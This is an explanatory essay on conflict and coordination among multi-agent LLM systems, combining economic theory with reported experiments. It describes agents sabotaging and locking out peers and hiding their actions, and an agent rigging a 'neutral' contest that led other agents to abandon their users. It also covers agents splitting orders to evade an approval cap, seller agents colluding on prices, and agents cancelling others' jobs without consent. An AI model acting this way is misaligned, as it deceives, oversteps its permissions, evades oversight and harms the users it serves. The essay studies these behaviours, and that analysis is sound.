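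With a bias of 0.3, delegation is the worst choice without a cap and the best with a cap of 0.7. The cap binds only when the unit needs more than 0.4, where it would otherwise spend furthest past any plausible need. Krishna and Morgan prove that a principal that can commit to both payments and decisions always does better than it would with unlimited delegation. For a bias of up to a third, their best contract combines the same cap with payments for modest requests.

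The orchestrator could also pay the unit for exact, honest reports, paying more the less the unit asks for. The payment that makes honesty the unit's best choice here is 2b(1 − θ), which averages 0.1 for a bias of 0.1. That is more than the 0.083 the orchestrator would lose by never requesting a report, so Krishna and Morgan find full honesty too expensive. A developer who rewards the unit with training points doesn't have this expense, but the formula contains b, so the developer has to know how biased the unit is.

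### Two units that must match

A budget share affects only one unit, but decisions on the ticket site often have to fit together. The frontend and backend units each choose how long to wait for a payment. The frontend unit knows what suits customers' connections, and the backend unit knows what suits the bank. If the page stops waiting long before the payment program does, customers will see a failure message and later find that they have paid.

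Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, study this kind of problem. Unit 1 chooses d₁ and has the loss

(d₁ − θ₁)² + δ(d₁ − d₂)²

where θ₁ is the choice that would best suit its local conditions, and δ is the importance of matching relative to adapting. Unit 2's loss has the same form. Each unit gives its own loss a weight of λ and the other's a weight of 1 − λ, with λ between one half and one. The orchestrator wants to minimise the sum of the two losses, but it knows only what the units report.

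If the orchestrator decides, it moves the two waiting times towards each other. The frontend unit expects this and exaggerates how unusual its customers are. When matching matters more, the orchestrator compromises more and the units exaggerate more. Each unit already knows its own conditions, so if the units decide for themselves, they need each other's messages only to match. As matching becomes more important, they pay more attention to each other and have less reason to exaggerate. They would always tell the orchestrator more than they tell each other, but the difference shrinks towards zero as δ grows.

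As a result, a greater need for coordination doesn't always call for central control. Alonso and colleagues prove that if λ is above one half but below 17/28, the units do better on their own, however large δ is. At that upper limit, a unit weights its own result about 1.5 times as heavily as the other's. The units also do better on their own when δ is small, even if they are completely selfish. The orchestrator does better when matching is important and the units are selfish enough.

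The paper's formulas indicate roughly how large these effects are. Losses below are scaled so that 100 is the system's loss if both units always used the same fixed waiting time.

| λ | δ | Loss if the orchestrator decides | Loss if the units decide | Loss with full information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 4 | 49.55 | 49.52 | 47.1 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 53.9 | 56.7 | 47.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 16.6 | 15.8 | 14.3 |

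The units' advantage in the first row is tiny. When units care almost as much about each other as about themselves, it hardly matters who decides, and the attention that central control requires could easily make delegation the better choice.

The history of General Motors fits the theory. Before 1918, division managers received a share of their own division's profits, and some could gain by acting against the company. The company later tied bonuses to its overall results as well and set up committees for engineers from different divisions to exchange information, while the managers kept their authority. Alfred Sloan, who ran the company for many years, thought the bonuses were almost as important as the committees in making decentralization work. This is a single company's account of itself, and Alonso and colleagues knew of no statistical test of their predictions.

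Their main model also assumes that both units decide at the same time. Agents that share a repository usually act in turn, which strengthens the case for central control. The unit that goes first favors its own interests because it knows the other will have to adjust, and the second unit exaggerates more to influence the first. When units act in turn and matching matters enough, the orchestrator does better at any λ above one half. At any given δ, though, units that are close enough to impartial still do better on their own.

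Divisions can also differ in how much coordination they need. Heikki Rantakari studied this case and, as Alonso and colleagues describe his work, found that it can be best to give one division all the decisions. Deimen (2023) compares divisions that differ in how much they matter to headquarters and in what they know. It finds that central control is often best when the divisions matter about equally, but sometimes the better-informed division should decide even if it matters less. Alonso (2009) finds that sharing control with an informed agent can improve its reports when the activities complement each other, but makes the reports worse when one activity can substitute for the other.

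### Reading the record and running the unit again

All of these results about reports assume cheap talk, which is communication that doesn't itself affect anyone's payoff and that the listener can't verify. An orchestrator may be able to verify much of what it is told. In the organisation that Zarov and colleagues trained, any agent can open the full record of any other. Looking up the page on which the backend unit based its claim about refunds takes far less work than reading the whole manual. Rauba and colleagues are right that watching everything takes a lot of resources, but an orchestrator can spot-check reports without watching everything.

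The budget example shows the most that a check can save. With a bias of 0.1, letting the unit decide loses only 0.01, so even perfect knowledge of θ can't save more than that. With a bias of 0.3 and a cap, perfect knowledge could save up to 0.054. Reading records is therefore most useful where the stakes are high or a unit's interests differ sharply from the system's. It is less useful if the written reasoning leaves out the real reasons for the decision.

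Unlike an employer, an orchestrator can also give the same worker the same task again with no memory of the first attempt. If the prompt stays the same, the second run will probably share the first one's bias, so agreement between them proves little. The orchestrator can learn more by removing the local objective from the prompt and comparing the answers, much as Zhou and colleagues did with different payoffs. For a task that takes hours, the error a full rerun would reveal may be too small to justify it.

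The theory also assumes that a unit anticipates how the orchestrator will interpret its report. A subagent whose prompt makes it ask for 0.1 too much every time may not. The orchestrator could then measure the excess and subtract it without losing anything, whereas a strategic unit would respond to the subtraction by asking for more. Training the orchestrator and its units together on separate rewards could teach the units to respond this way. Moonshot's method freezes the subagents while the orchestrator learns, which would prevent them from learning this during that period.

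A commitment not to interfere is easier to enforce in software than in a company. Managers can break their word, but a developer can remove the orchestrator's permission to override a unit, or enforce a spending cap that neither the orchestrator nor the unit can change. Alonso and colleagues' limit of one message per unit is less realistic, because language-model agents can exchange dozens, and repeated rounds of talk can lead to outcomes that one round can't.

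## Units with conflicting mandates

The frontend and backend units could disagree about how long to wait for a payment, but they shared the goal of matching their waiting times. Talking helps less when one unit can follow its orders only by undoing the other's work.

### The inventory agent and the cash-flow agent

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Gradient Institute, 2025) illustrates such a conflict with an invented retail company. One agent manages inventory and must maximise the fill rate, or how often products are available when customers order them. Another manages cash flow and must minimise the money tied up in unsold goods.

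The inventory agent notices that a product occasionally sells out, so it orders enough to keep three months' supply in reserve. This ties up cash, so the cash-flow agent delays purchase orders. The inventory agent then marks every order as critical, which forces the company to process it immediately. The cash-flow agent then requires the chief financial officer's approval for any order above $10,000, so the inventory agent splits large orders into purchases of $9,999.

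The company no longer gets bulk discounts. It runs out of goods when the delays succeed and has too many when the critical orders go through. Its profit collapses, although both agents technically meet their metrics. The Gradient Institute doesn't explain how the fill rate stays high when goods keep running out, but an average across products could hide the shortages. If the company sells a thousand products, running out of one barely changes the overall rate.

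Some more invented figures show why the fight costs more than a compromise would. Suppose the product's monthly cost to the company, in thousands of dollars, depends on the reserve as follows:

| Reserve | Lost sales | Cost of tied-up cash | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| One month | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Two months | 1.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Three months | 1 | 6 | 7 |

The inventory agent considers only lost sales and aims for three months' reserve, while the cash-flow agent considers only tied-up cash and aims for none. One month would be best for the company. If their conflict leaves the company with no reserve half the time and three months' reserve the other half, the average reserve is a sensible month and a half, but the average cost is 8. If the inventory agent always prevailed, the cost would be only 7, and the company would keep its discounts.

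On the ticket site, each unit made one harmful change and then had no reason to make another. Here, every move gives the other agent a reason to respond, and the Gradient Institute warns that such interactions may never settle. The agents also follow their instructions only in a narrow sense. An employee who split orders to avoid an approval limit could be disciplined, although in this case the rival agent set the limit as one of its own moves.

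Another of the institute's invented cases looks similar, but the problem arises because two agents don't know what the other is doing. A forecasting agent predicts that demand for retro games consoles will surge by 300%. One agent places huge orders, assuming the price will stay the same, while another raises the price by 250%. Customers lose interest just as the consoles arrive. A message between the two agents might have prevented this. The inventory and cash-flow agents, by contrast, could see each other's moves and reacted to them.

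### Keeping out of one another's files

Agents can avoid such fights by working on separate things. Some models did this extensively in an Anthropic experiment that gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a browser-based text fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and all of them shared a forum and a code repository. The swarms ran on five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

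Anthropic measured coordination in two ways. One was the share of pull requests that the agents had merged by the end. A pull request is a proposal to add a set of changes to the main version of the code. The other was code sharing, which measures how far an agent works in files that others also write. If an agent wrote a proportion w of a file, its code sharing for that file is 1 − w. Its overall score is the average over all its files, weighted by w:

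code sharing = Σ w(1 − w) / Σ w

An agent that wrote all of one file and a tenth of another has a code-sharing score of about 0.08. One that wrote half of each of two files scores 0.5, and one that wrote a tenth of each of five files scores 0.9. *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a LessWrong post, concludes that tiny edits don't make an agent look collaborative. This is true if the agent also has files of its own, but an agent that makes only tiny edits scores very high. A high score therefore means little unless the agents also manage to merge their work.

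The older models shared files but had trouble merging their changes. In swarms of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, and they closed few of them. The share they merged fell steeply as their swarms grew. Clashing edits may explain the drop. If any two agents that edit the same file have a 5% chance of making changes that clash, an agent that shares the file with 9 others avoids every clash 63% of the time, but one that shares it with 79 others does so only 2% of the time. The effect would be weaker in real swarms, which spread their work over many files, and an agent that works alone in its file avoids these clashes.

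Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents mostly did that. Cursor's subplanners also owned separate parts of the work, but a root planner above them was responsible for the whole. Agents that merely stay out of one another's files can merge nearly everything without settling how the parts should fit together. On the ticket site, units that behaved this way would never switch to a new format for seat numbers, because the switch requires changes in both units' files.

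It's hard to tell from the experiment how much harm this avoidance does. Sonnet 5 agents worked in shared files and still merged most of their changes, so keeping apart isn't the only way to avoid clashes. But the games were poor whichever model built them. They ran at unplayable speeds, had baffling interfaces and were very hard to learn. Anthropic thinks the models have poor taste in games, and if so, better teamwork might not have helped much.

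Changing how the agents were organised also made little difference. One prompt told them to form teams and work together. Another specified the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. A third made one agent the CEO and told the others to take assignments from it. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiments, argues that the CEO had no real authority because it couldn't cancel work, manage a budget or refer unclear questions to a person.

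### Three languages for one backend

Giving agents separate files doesn't help when they need to change the same thing in incompatible ways. The three copies of a model that sabotaged one another in Anthropic's migration experiment had this problem because they were told to rewrite the same Python backend in different languages (Rust, Go and TypeScript). The backend ran on a fourth machine that all three could reach. At first, none knew the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours for each of six Claude models, the five from the game experiment and Mythos 5.

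All the models quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They began to cut off one another's access, stop one another's programs and conceal what they were doing. The assumption was wrong but easy to make, because an agent whose work keeps disappearing can't tell from that alone whether the cause is an attacker or another agent with different orders. If it suspects an attacker, it sees sabotage as self-defence, and its sabotage gives the other agents more reason to suspect an attack.

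Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, and by passivity if all but one gave up. It ended in a truce if all three agreed on how to resolve the conflict. The remaining episodes had no settlement.

According to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of their episodes, and Sonnet 5 had the next highest share of truces. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all, and dozens were still unsettled after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly reached some settlement within two hours.

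The 98% figure measures how the episodes ended more than how the agents behaved along the way. In some Mythos episodes that Anthropic counted as truces, one agent first locked the others out and later reversed the lockout. Agents that are better at carrying out tasks can also lock others out sooner, and Anthropic's researchers note that Mythos-class models often managed to do so before resolving anything productively.

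Some agents considered the harm. A Mythos Preview agent thought about removing the others' access and noted that this might hurt "real colleagues", but weighed this against the risk of an endless fight that would leave the backend unusable. In many episodes that ended in a truce, the agents realised that the others had conflicting orders and weren't hostile. They apologised in notes attached to the code, removed their harmful programs and asked for a human to intervene.

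### A contest with a favourite

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter among themselves by holding a performance contest between the languages, with the winner to keep the backend. In one episode, the agent told to use Rust proposed the contest because it expected to win, and in its reasoning described the plan as "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for criteria that would favour Rust but seem neutral enough for the others to accept. Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents gave up the backend, abandoning their users' instructions.

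Whoever chooses the criterion can often choose the winner. Suppose the theatre had three versions of its backend, written in Rust, Go and TypeScript. The Rust version might handle the most requests per second, the Go version might take the least time to build, and TypeScript might be the only language the theatre's own programmers know. A theatre that sells a few hundred tickets a night would probably care most about whether its programmers know the language, which a performance contest wouldn't measure.

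*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* concludes that the truce succeeded but the delegation failed, because two of the three users didn't get what they had asked for. But only one version could replace the backend, so picking any language would have disappointed at least two users. The stronger objection is that agents that held a contest made a choice that belonged to the users, whereas agents that cleaned up and asked for a human left it to them. Both outcomes count as truces, so the 98% doesn't show how often the users kept that choice.

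The contest also changed whom the losing agents served. The Go agent served its own user at first, but after it agreed to step aside, its behaviour favoured the Rust agent's user, although nobody had changed its orders. Cooperation among agents can leave people outside the agreement worse off, as it did when sellers in the same set of experiments fixed prices.

### Whether a common superior would have helped

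The three agents could leave a request for a human, but they had no common superior to rule on the conflict during the episode. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) examines milder conflicts of this kind and tests adding such a superior. In one of its four settings, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent with a list of jobs to run overnight. The agents shared a token budget that was too small to run all the jobs. Each researcher explained how important their own jobs were, but nobody was responsible for comparing them.

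The score is the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible result:

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent acts for all users | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, with messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, without messages | 7% | 2% |

Open conflict explains only part of the loss. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Larger teams also lost value by using tokens on jobs they didn't finish.

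Paliskara and colleagues then gave the Claude teams a lead, an extra agent that had no jobs of its own and was told to get the most value from the budget. Some leads were the only agents that could change jobs, while others could only give advice. Teams with either kind of lead did better than leaderless teams at every size. When the lead was also told to rank jobs by value, teams with 4 or 8 users even beat the single agent that acted for everyone.

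This counts against the view that the CEO in the game experiment failed because it lacked authority, since leads that could only advise had no power over the other agents either. The difference may come from the task. A lead can rank jobs by value and tell the others which to run first, but a CEO has no comparable way to test whether a game is fun.

A clear priority can sometimes replace a superior. In another setting, four users each wanted a fix added to a program before a release, and there wasn't time to check every fix. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 81% of the value of the best release plan, compared with 92% for one agent acting for everyone. The teams reached 97% when they had a lead, the release manager's order of priority and a decision to drop the last fix. They did about as well when they had the order of priority but no lead. The retail company could likewise have told both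 its agents to keep one month's supply.

Agents that represent different users can also be too reluctant to conflict with each other. Paliskara and colleagues simulated a fully booked clinic, where an agent could get an urgent patient seen in time only by moving someone else's routine appointment. Opus 5 agents often booked a later day instead. When each patient explained the whole problem in one call, these later bookings accounted for 75% of the patients who missed their deadline. After the researchers told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, use relevant information from other callers and book before ending the call, the share of cases in which the urgent patient was seen in time and the displaced patient got a new appointment rose from 70.5% to 95.3%.

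### What the conflicts show about motive

The migration experiment doesn't show that the Rust agent preferred Rust. The agents would presumably have switched sides if Anthropic had swapped their orders. The agents that lost the contests also gave up their languages without resisting, which would be surprising if they had a lasting attachment to them.

The orders explain the agents' goals but only partly their methods. An instruction to rewrite a backend doesn't include sabotaging a colleague. One Opus 4.8 agent later admitted in writing that it had "behaved badly" by hiding a program from its peers.

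Models also choose different methods in the same situation. In the experiment with the shared token budget, agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut back other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. (Sonnet 5 judged whether there had been consent.) This interference isn't clear evidence of selfishness, because episodes with it usually achieved more in total than others in the same scenario. An orchestrator might also stop a minor job to save tokens for an important one, but the other users hadn't given these agents the right to make that decision.

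More capable models don't reliably cooperate more. Mythos 5 had the most truces, but Sonnet 5 came second, ahead of the more capable Mythos Preview. Anthropic suspects that cooperation also requires an agent to consider what the others are trying to do and how they will react, and it attributes the worst behaviour of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to their failure to do so. That would make their escalation partly a lack of skill, though a different skill from the one needed to rewrite a backend.

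These results are a poor guide to how often such fights happen in practice. Anthropic says that behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the migration experiment, but its researchers deliberately gave the agents contradictory orders and full control of the machine, a combination that *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* describes as rare in normal use. Two further experiments would help clarify the agents' motives, one telling them from the start that their colleagues had different orders and the other letting them ask an orchestrator for a ruling. If either change stopped the sabotage, the lack of that information or of someone to settle the conflict would be a better explanation than a wish to win.

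## When members gain by keeping a group closed

The agents in Anthropic's migration experiment clashed because they had different orders. Agents with the same orders can also work against another agent by refusing to let it join them. They have a reason to refuse if each new member leaves less for the others.

### A sixth agent that would help

Suppose several agents on the ticket site form a group. Each could produce 12, but the time they spend coordinating lowers the group's output by the square of its size, and running the group costs 20. With n members, the group's work is then worth

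V(n) = 12n − n² − 20

and the members divide this equally.

| Members | Total | Each member's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 7 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 12 | 3 |
| 5 | 15 | 3 |
| 6 | 16 | 2.67 |
| 7 | 15 | 2.14 |

A sixth member would raise the total from 15 to 16 but cut each member's share from 3 to about 2.67. The newcomer would add 1 and take about 2.67, and the difference would come out of the other five shares. The five therefore do better by refusing it, even if they have nothing against it and expect it to work well.

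In *The Firm in Illyria* (1958), Benjamin Ward analysed this problem in firms whose workers run them and share the income. An ordinary owner hires another worker if that worker adds more than the wage, but Ward's workers admit one only if their average income goes up. His best-known result is that the members may want a smaller firm when its product becomes more valuable. If the price of the group's output doubles and the running cost stays at 20, three members get 11.33 each, four get 11 and six get 8.67. The total is still highest with six members, but the members would now prefer a group of three. Extra members were useful mainly for sharing the running cost, which matters less when the output is worth more.

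James Buchanan's *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965) looks at people who share a facility such as a swimming pool. Each new member lowers the others' share of the cost but makes the pool more crowded. In the example, adding a sixth member reduces each person's share of the running cost from 4 to 3.33, but the extra coordination costs each of them 1.

Keeping an agent out of a group isn't necessarily wasteful, because excluded agents can form another group. With twelve agents and enough similar work, three groups of four would produce 36 in total, compared with 32 for two groups of six. Refusing a sixth agent therefore hurts the system only if that agent would add less elsewhere than the 1 it would add to the group.

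On the ticket site, the orchestrator would normally decide who joins a group, but the group's members could still keep newcomers out. In the 1980s, Assar Lindbeck and Dennis Snower developed the insider-outsider theory to explain why firms don't replace their staff with unemployed people who would work for less. Hiring, training and dismissing people costs money, which lets insiders keep their wages above what outsiders would accept. Insiders can also make newcomers less productive by refusing to help them. Suppose the orchestrator adds the sixth agent, the other five ignore its questions, and the total falls to 14.5. The orchestrator may conclude that the newcomer is useless and remove it. But the total could also fall to 14.5 because the newcomer didn't know the group's conventions.

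### When a group is stable

In a hedonic game, agents sort themselves into groups, and each cares only about who is in its own group. Anna Bogomolnaia and Matthew Jackson compared several kinds of stability for such games in *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (2002). Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, apply these ideas to language models and define three of them:

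- A division into groups is Nash-stable if no agent would rather move to another group or work alone.
- It is individually stable if no agent can gain by moving without making a member of the group it joins worse off.
- It is core-stable if no set of agents could form a new group in which all of them would be better off.

Suppose there are six agents in the example, and an agent left on its own does nothing and gets 0.

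| Division | Total | Nash-stable | Individually stable | Core-stable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five together, one outside | 15 | No | Yes | Yes |
| All six together | 16 | Yes | Yes | No |

When five agents are together, the outsider would like to join them, but the five would be worse off if it did. When all six are together, no agent gains by leaving alone, but any five could leave as a group and get 3 each instead of 2.67. So which division lasts depends on whether an outsider needs permission to join and whether members can act together to expel one of their own.

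### Who has to agree before an agent joins

Anyone may join a group under open membership, while exclusive membership requires the existing members to agree first. *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division* (Bloch, 1996) studies a strict form of exclusive membership. One player proposes a group, and every prospective member has to accept. A player who refuses makes the next proposal. Once a group has formed, it can't break up or take in anyone else, and the remaining players continue without it.

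If the six agents in the example played this game, the first could propose a group of four or a group of five, since both give it 3. The others it named would accept, because no other group would give them more. If it chose four, the remaining two agents could produce nothing of value as a pair, and the total would be 12 instead of 16, but the four members would be no worse off.

Bloch also allows a player's payoff to depend on which groups the others form, which a hedonic game rules out. Sang-Seung Yi showed in *Stable Coalition Structures with Externalities* (1997) that when a group harms outsiders, they want to join it, so open membership can lead to a single group of everyone, while exclusive membership usually does not. Two units would harm outsiders in this way if they pooled their slots on a test server and made everyone else wait longer.

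Other groups benefit outsiders, who may prefer to enjoy the results without doing any of the work. If a few units maintain tests that every unit can run, for example, the difficulty is getting units to join and stay. *Membership Rules and Stability of Coalition Structures in Positive Externality Games* (Finus and Rundshagen, 2009) finds that such agreements are easier to sustain under exclusive membership, and easier still when forming a group requires more consensus. This is probably because a member that wants to switch groups then needs the other group's consent, so it has fewer chances to leave.

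*Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers* reaches a similar conclusion about firms that do research together. It finds that when firms learn a lot from one another's results, exclusive membership leads the industry to invest more in research than open membership does. A group of all the firms would be best for society, but it rarely forms under either rule.

How a group divides its earnings matters as much as its membership rule. If the sixth agent in the example accepted 0.5 instead of an equal share, the other five would split 15.5 and get 3.1 each, so they would gain by letting it in. Bloch excludes such deals by assuming the division is fixed in advance. Eyckmans and Finus (2009) instead look for the division that gives the highest total welfare a stable group can achieve.

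### What subagents would have to share

For subagents, the closest equivalent to a wage is a share of a fixed budget of tokens or computing time, and each member's share shrinks when a newcomer joins. If five agents split a million tokens equally, each gets 200,000, and a sixth agent reduces that to about 167,000. The five have a reason to refuse the newcomer only if the lost tokens would have improved their own scores by more than the newcomer's help does.

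When every agent is credited with the group's full result, one agent's credit doesn't reduce another's. Credit becomes scarce if a developer instead divides the result among the agents by estimating how much each contributed. If a sixth agent then joins a group of five, its credit comes partly from the others unless it raises the group's result by at least as much as it receives.

A new member also dilutes the influence of existing members. Three agents that always vote together control a group of five, but not a group of six, where a majority takes four votes. So they might oppose a useful sixth member even if they would lose no tokens or credit.

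A newcomer may also threaten an existing role, as when a payments unit takes over part of the backend unit's work. This matters less for a subagent that stops running when its task is done, but it could still matter if the subagent's score depends on how much work it handles, or if it has instructions to protect its area.

If each member's reward is V(n) itself, members no longer gain by refusing an agent that would help the group. A sixth agent would raise everyone's reward from 15 to 16, and a seventh would lower it to 15. The members would admit the sixth and refuse the seventh, which is also best for the group as a whole.

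Rewarding members on a total helps the system only if that total covers the whole system. Suppose the sixth agent already adds 4 to another unit's result. Moving it would gain 1 here and lose 4 there, but a group rewarded on its own total would still benefit from admitting it. Rewarding members on their group's total can therefore stop them from refusing useful agents but lead them to take agents that are more useful elsewhere.

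### Favouring members and refusing entrants

A group favours its members if it gives them more points, votes or trust than it gives others. It refuses an entrant if it stops that agent from joining. A group can do either without the other. The five agents in the example turn the sixth away because of the share it would take, but they might treat it like the others if the orchestrator forced them to accept it. A group that admits anyone may still favour its oldest members. Agents can also exclude someone already in the group, as the consultancy agents did when they dropped objectors from their emails.

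Guo and colleagues let language models choose their own groups. Six agents, running on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 models from 2024, answered questions that called for mathematics, factual knowledge or logic. In each round, the agents said whether they wanted to stay in their group or move, and at most one moved. An episode ended when nobody wanted to move, or after 30 rounds. With a simple prompt, 41.8% of 400 episodes ended in a Nash-stable division. This rose to 73.2% with a longer prompt that led the agents to compare skills, estimate what each group could achieve and consider the effort of coordinating. The longer prompt also raised how often the agents gave the same answer when asked the same question again, from 64% to 86%.

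In this experiment, a division is stable once no agent says it wants to move, even if some agents would receive more in other groups. Guo and colleagues calculate a group's value by averaging its best score in each of the three skills and subtracting a penalty for coordination, then divide the result equally among its members. By this formula, every agent would get more than 0.5 on its own and at most about 0.19 in a pair. Yet in one episode that ended in a stable division, an agent joined two others because its mathematics complemented their factual knowledge. The formula may be a poor measure of how useful the groups were, since mixed teams answered more accurately than teams running on a single kind of model. Because an agent could join any group without permission, the experiment couldn't show whether members would have refused a newcomer.

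In Chen's point-sharing experiment, agents favoured their own group mostly after seeing groups favour themselves. When the scripted history showed everyone dividing points evenly, favouritism fell to 1.6 points or less on every model. When it showed the agent's own group favouring the other group, the agents also favoured the other group, by as much as 9 points. An individual's past behaviour could also outweigh group membership. If one member had been stingy towards the agent and one outsider generous, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured the member.

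The effect also depended on how the task was presented. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed the effect of history on some of the small and medium-sized models. In a version with rich and poor groups, showing everyone's wealth reduced GPT-4.1 mini's favouritism from 6.7 points to 4.0.

Chen offered agents in three groups of four a free move to another group, and they could keep their wealth. Agents on 8 of the 15 models turned down every offer, and those on six others accepted at most 10%. An invitation from the richest other group persuaded all the GPT-4o mini agents and 93% of the GPT-4o agents to move, but no more than 3% of agents on six stronger models. The agents often had little wish to leave, but the groups had no say in who joined. Members gave newcomers few points, which is favouritism rather than a refusal to admit them.

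Del Giudice and colleagues used a game that comes closer to exclusion. In each round, every agent voted to remove another, and an agent left if about two-thirds of the group voted against it. The game ended in success when the group shrank to the size of its smallest model family. The researchers looked for clusters of agents that voted alike and compared these with the family labels, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The match was at most 0.08 when the agents couldn't see any labels and between 0.55 and 0.76 when they could see the true ones. In leader elections with true labels, it was between 0.24 and 0.53.

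The blocs made it harder to finish the task. With 12 agents, groups that saw the labels completed the removal game 61% as often as groups that didn't. In another test, agents elected a leader whose answer to a difficult science question counted as the group's answer, and groups that saw the labels were right about a tenth less often. Hiding the labels prevented blocs in all 12 configurations the researchers tried. They suggest that the orchestrator record which model each agent runs on without showing the agents.

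The removal game still doesn't test whether agents would refuse a useful newcomer. Its rules required the agents to remove someone, and nobody new ever applied to join. The votes show which agents sided with each other when they had to choose someone to remove.

Labels also affect whom agents believe. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measured how often models gave in to a majority. They did so 13.3% of the time when they knew nothing about the majority's identity, and 7.6% of the time when it belonged to another group. They were more likely to follow their own group, even when it was wrong, and the same pattern appeared with model families. Models didn't resist a human majority in this way. A newcomer from another model family could therefore join a team easily and still have trouble convincing it that it had made a mistake.

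Blocs don't always last. In *NomicLaw* (2025), language models proposed laws, argued for them and voted. In groups that mixed different models, an agent joined or left the winning bloc from one round to the next about 39% of the time, though the rate varied a lot. Alliances that shift this often would have difficulty keeping anyone out for long.

None of these experiments let members vote on whether to admit someone. A direct test could give five agents the payoffs from the first table in this section and have a sixth apply to join. In one version, the agents would divide the total equally, and in the other, each would receive the full total. If they refused the sixth agent only when they had to divide the total, the smaller share would explain the refusal. If they refused it in both versions, researchers could then hide its label or give it a good record to find out what the members objected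 to.

### Sellers that kept their prices up

A coalition can also harm outsiders without deciding who may join. Anthropic put three to eight agents into a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers of the same product compete on price. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit.

Suppose five sellers buy a product for $10 and there are 100 customers, who all go to the cheapest seller. If everyone charges $15, each seller makes a $100 profit. A seller that drops its price to $14.99 gets all the customers and makes $499, but the others can then cut their prices too. Competition would push the price down to about $10 in a single round, but over many rounds sellers may keep it high because each expects a price cut to start a price war.

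When Anthropic's agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic then removed all direct communication, but the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

The messages in the private channel show a deliberate agreement. Matching prices on a public board are harder to interpret, because agents in similar situations often make the same choice. In an early version of the game-building experiment, for example, 18 of 30 agents gave their new branch of the code the same name. Similar behaviour can also hurt the agents. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players do best together if they cooperate but each is tempted to defect, the agents could talk to one another but still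 all defected at the same time and lost much of their reward.

Buyers pay the higher price whether or not the sellers agreed on it, but the distinction matters to a developer who wants to stop the behaviour. Closing the private channel would remove the written agreement, but sellers who could see one another's prices could still keep them high. Similarly, units on the ticket site could all raise their requests for computing time if they can read each other's requests on a shared task list.

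No new seller entered the game after prices settled, so the game didn't test for favouritism or refusal. The theory suggests that the sellers would have disliked an entrant. In the example, a sixth seller charging $15 would reduce each existing seller's profit from $100 to about $83, and one charging less would take all their customers. The existing sellers couldn't have voted to keep it out, so they could only have shared the market with it or cut their prices until it left.

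### How a group's position becomes fixed

Even a group that admits everyone can be closed to new ideas if newcomers adopt the group's existing position. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied groups of 50 agents that chose between two opinions. At each step, one randomly selected agent saw all the others' current opinions and then stated its own. The agents had no memory of earlier steps.

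Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, nearly all the choices fitted one formula. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion is

P(m) = ½ · {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

where m is the group's current position, from −1 if everyone holds the second opinion to 1 if everyone holds the first. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, h measures the model's own preference for the first opinion, and tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

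Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1, a slight preference for the first opinion. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses the first opinion about 60% of the time, so the group tends to move that way. But if 48 of the 50 agents already hold the second opinion, an agent chooses the first only about 4% of the time. The group can then stay for a long time with an opinion it wouldn't have reached from an even start. With this β, a preference above about 0.27 would pull the group back to the first opinion.

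Groups could get stuck like this for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with the model Gemma 3 27B, 60% with Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT. They could also stay stuck after outside pressure ended. In one test, De Marzo and colleagues took a group of 50 agents, added 35 that never changed their opinion, and removed those 35 once the group had switched sides. The group kept its new opinion. On a question about energy sources, where the model's own preference was stronger, the group returned to its original opinion even after the researchers had added and removed 225 such agents.

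A group's size affects which position it settles on. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) used a naming game. Randomly paired agents each picked one of two words, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. To simulate large groups, the researchers recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible history, then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities.

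As groups grew, chance mattered less, and more of the runs ended with the same word. For one pair of words, groups of three GPT-4o agents settled on the word that won more often in 60% of runs. The share rose to 72% with ten agents, 98% with 100 and practically 100% with 1,000. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents for one combination of model and words to about 10,000 for another.

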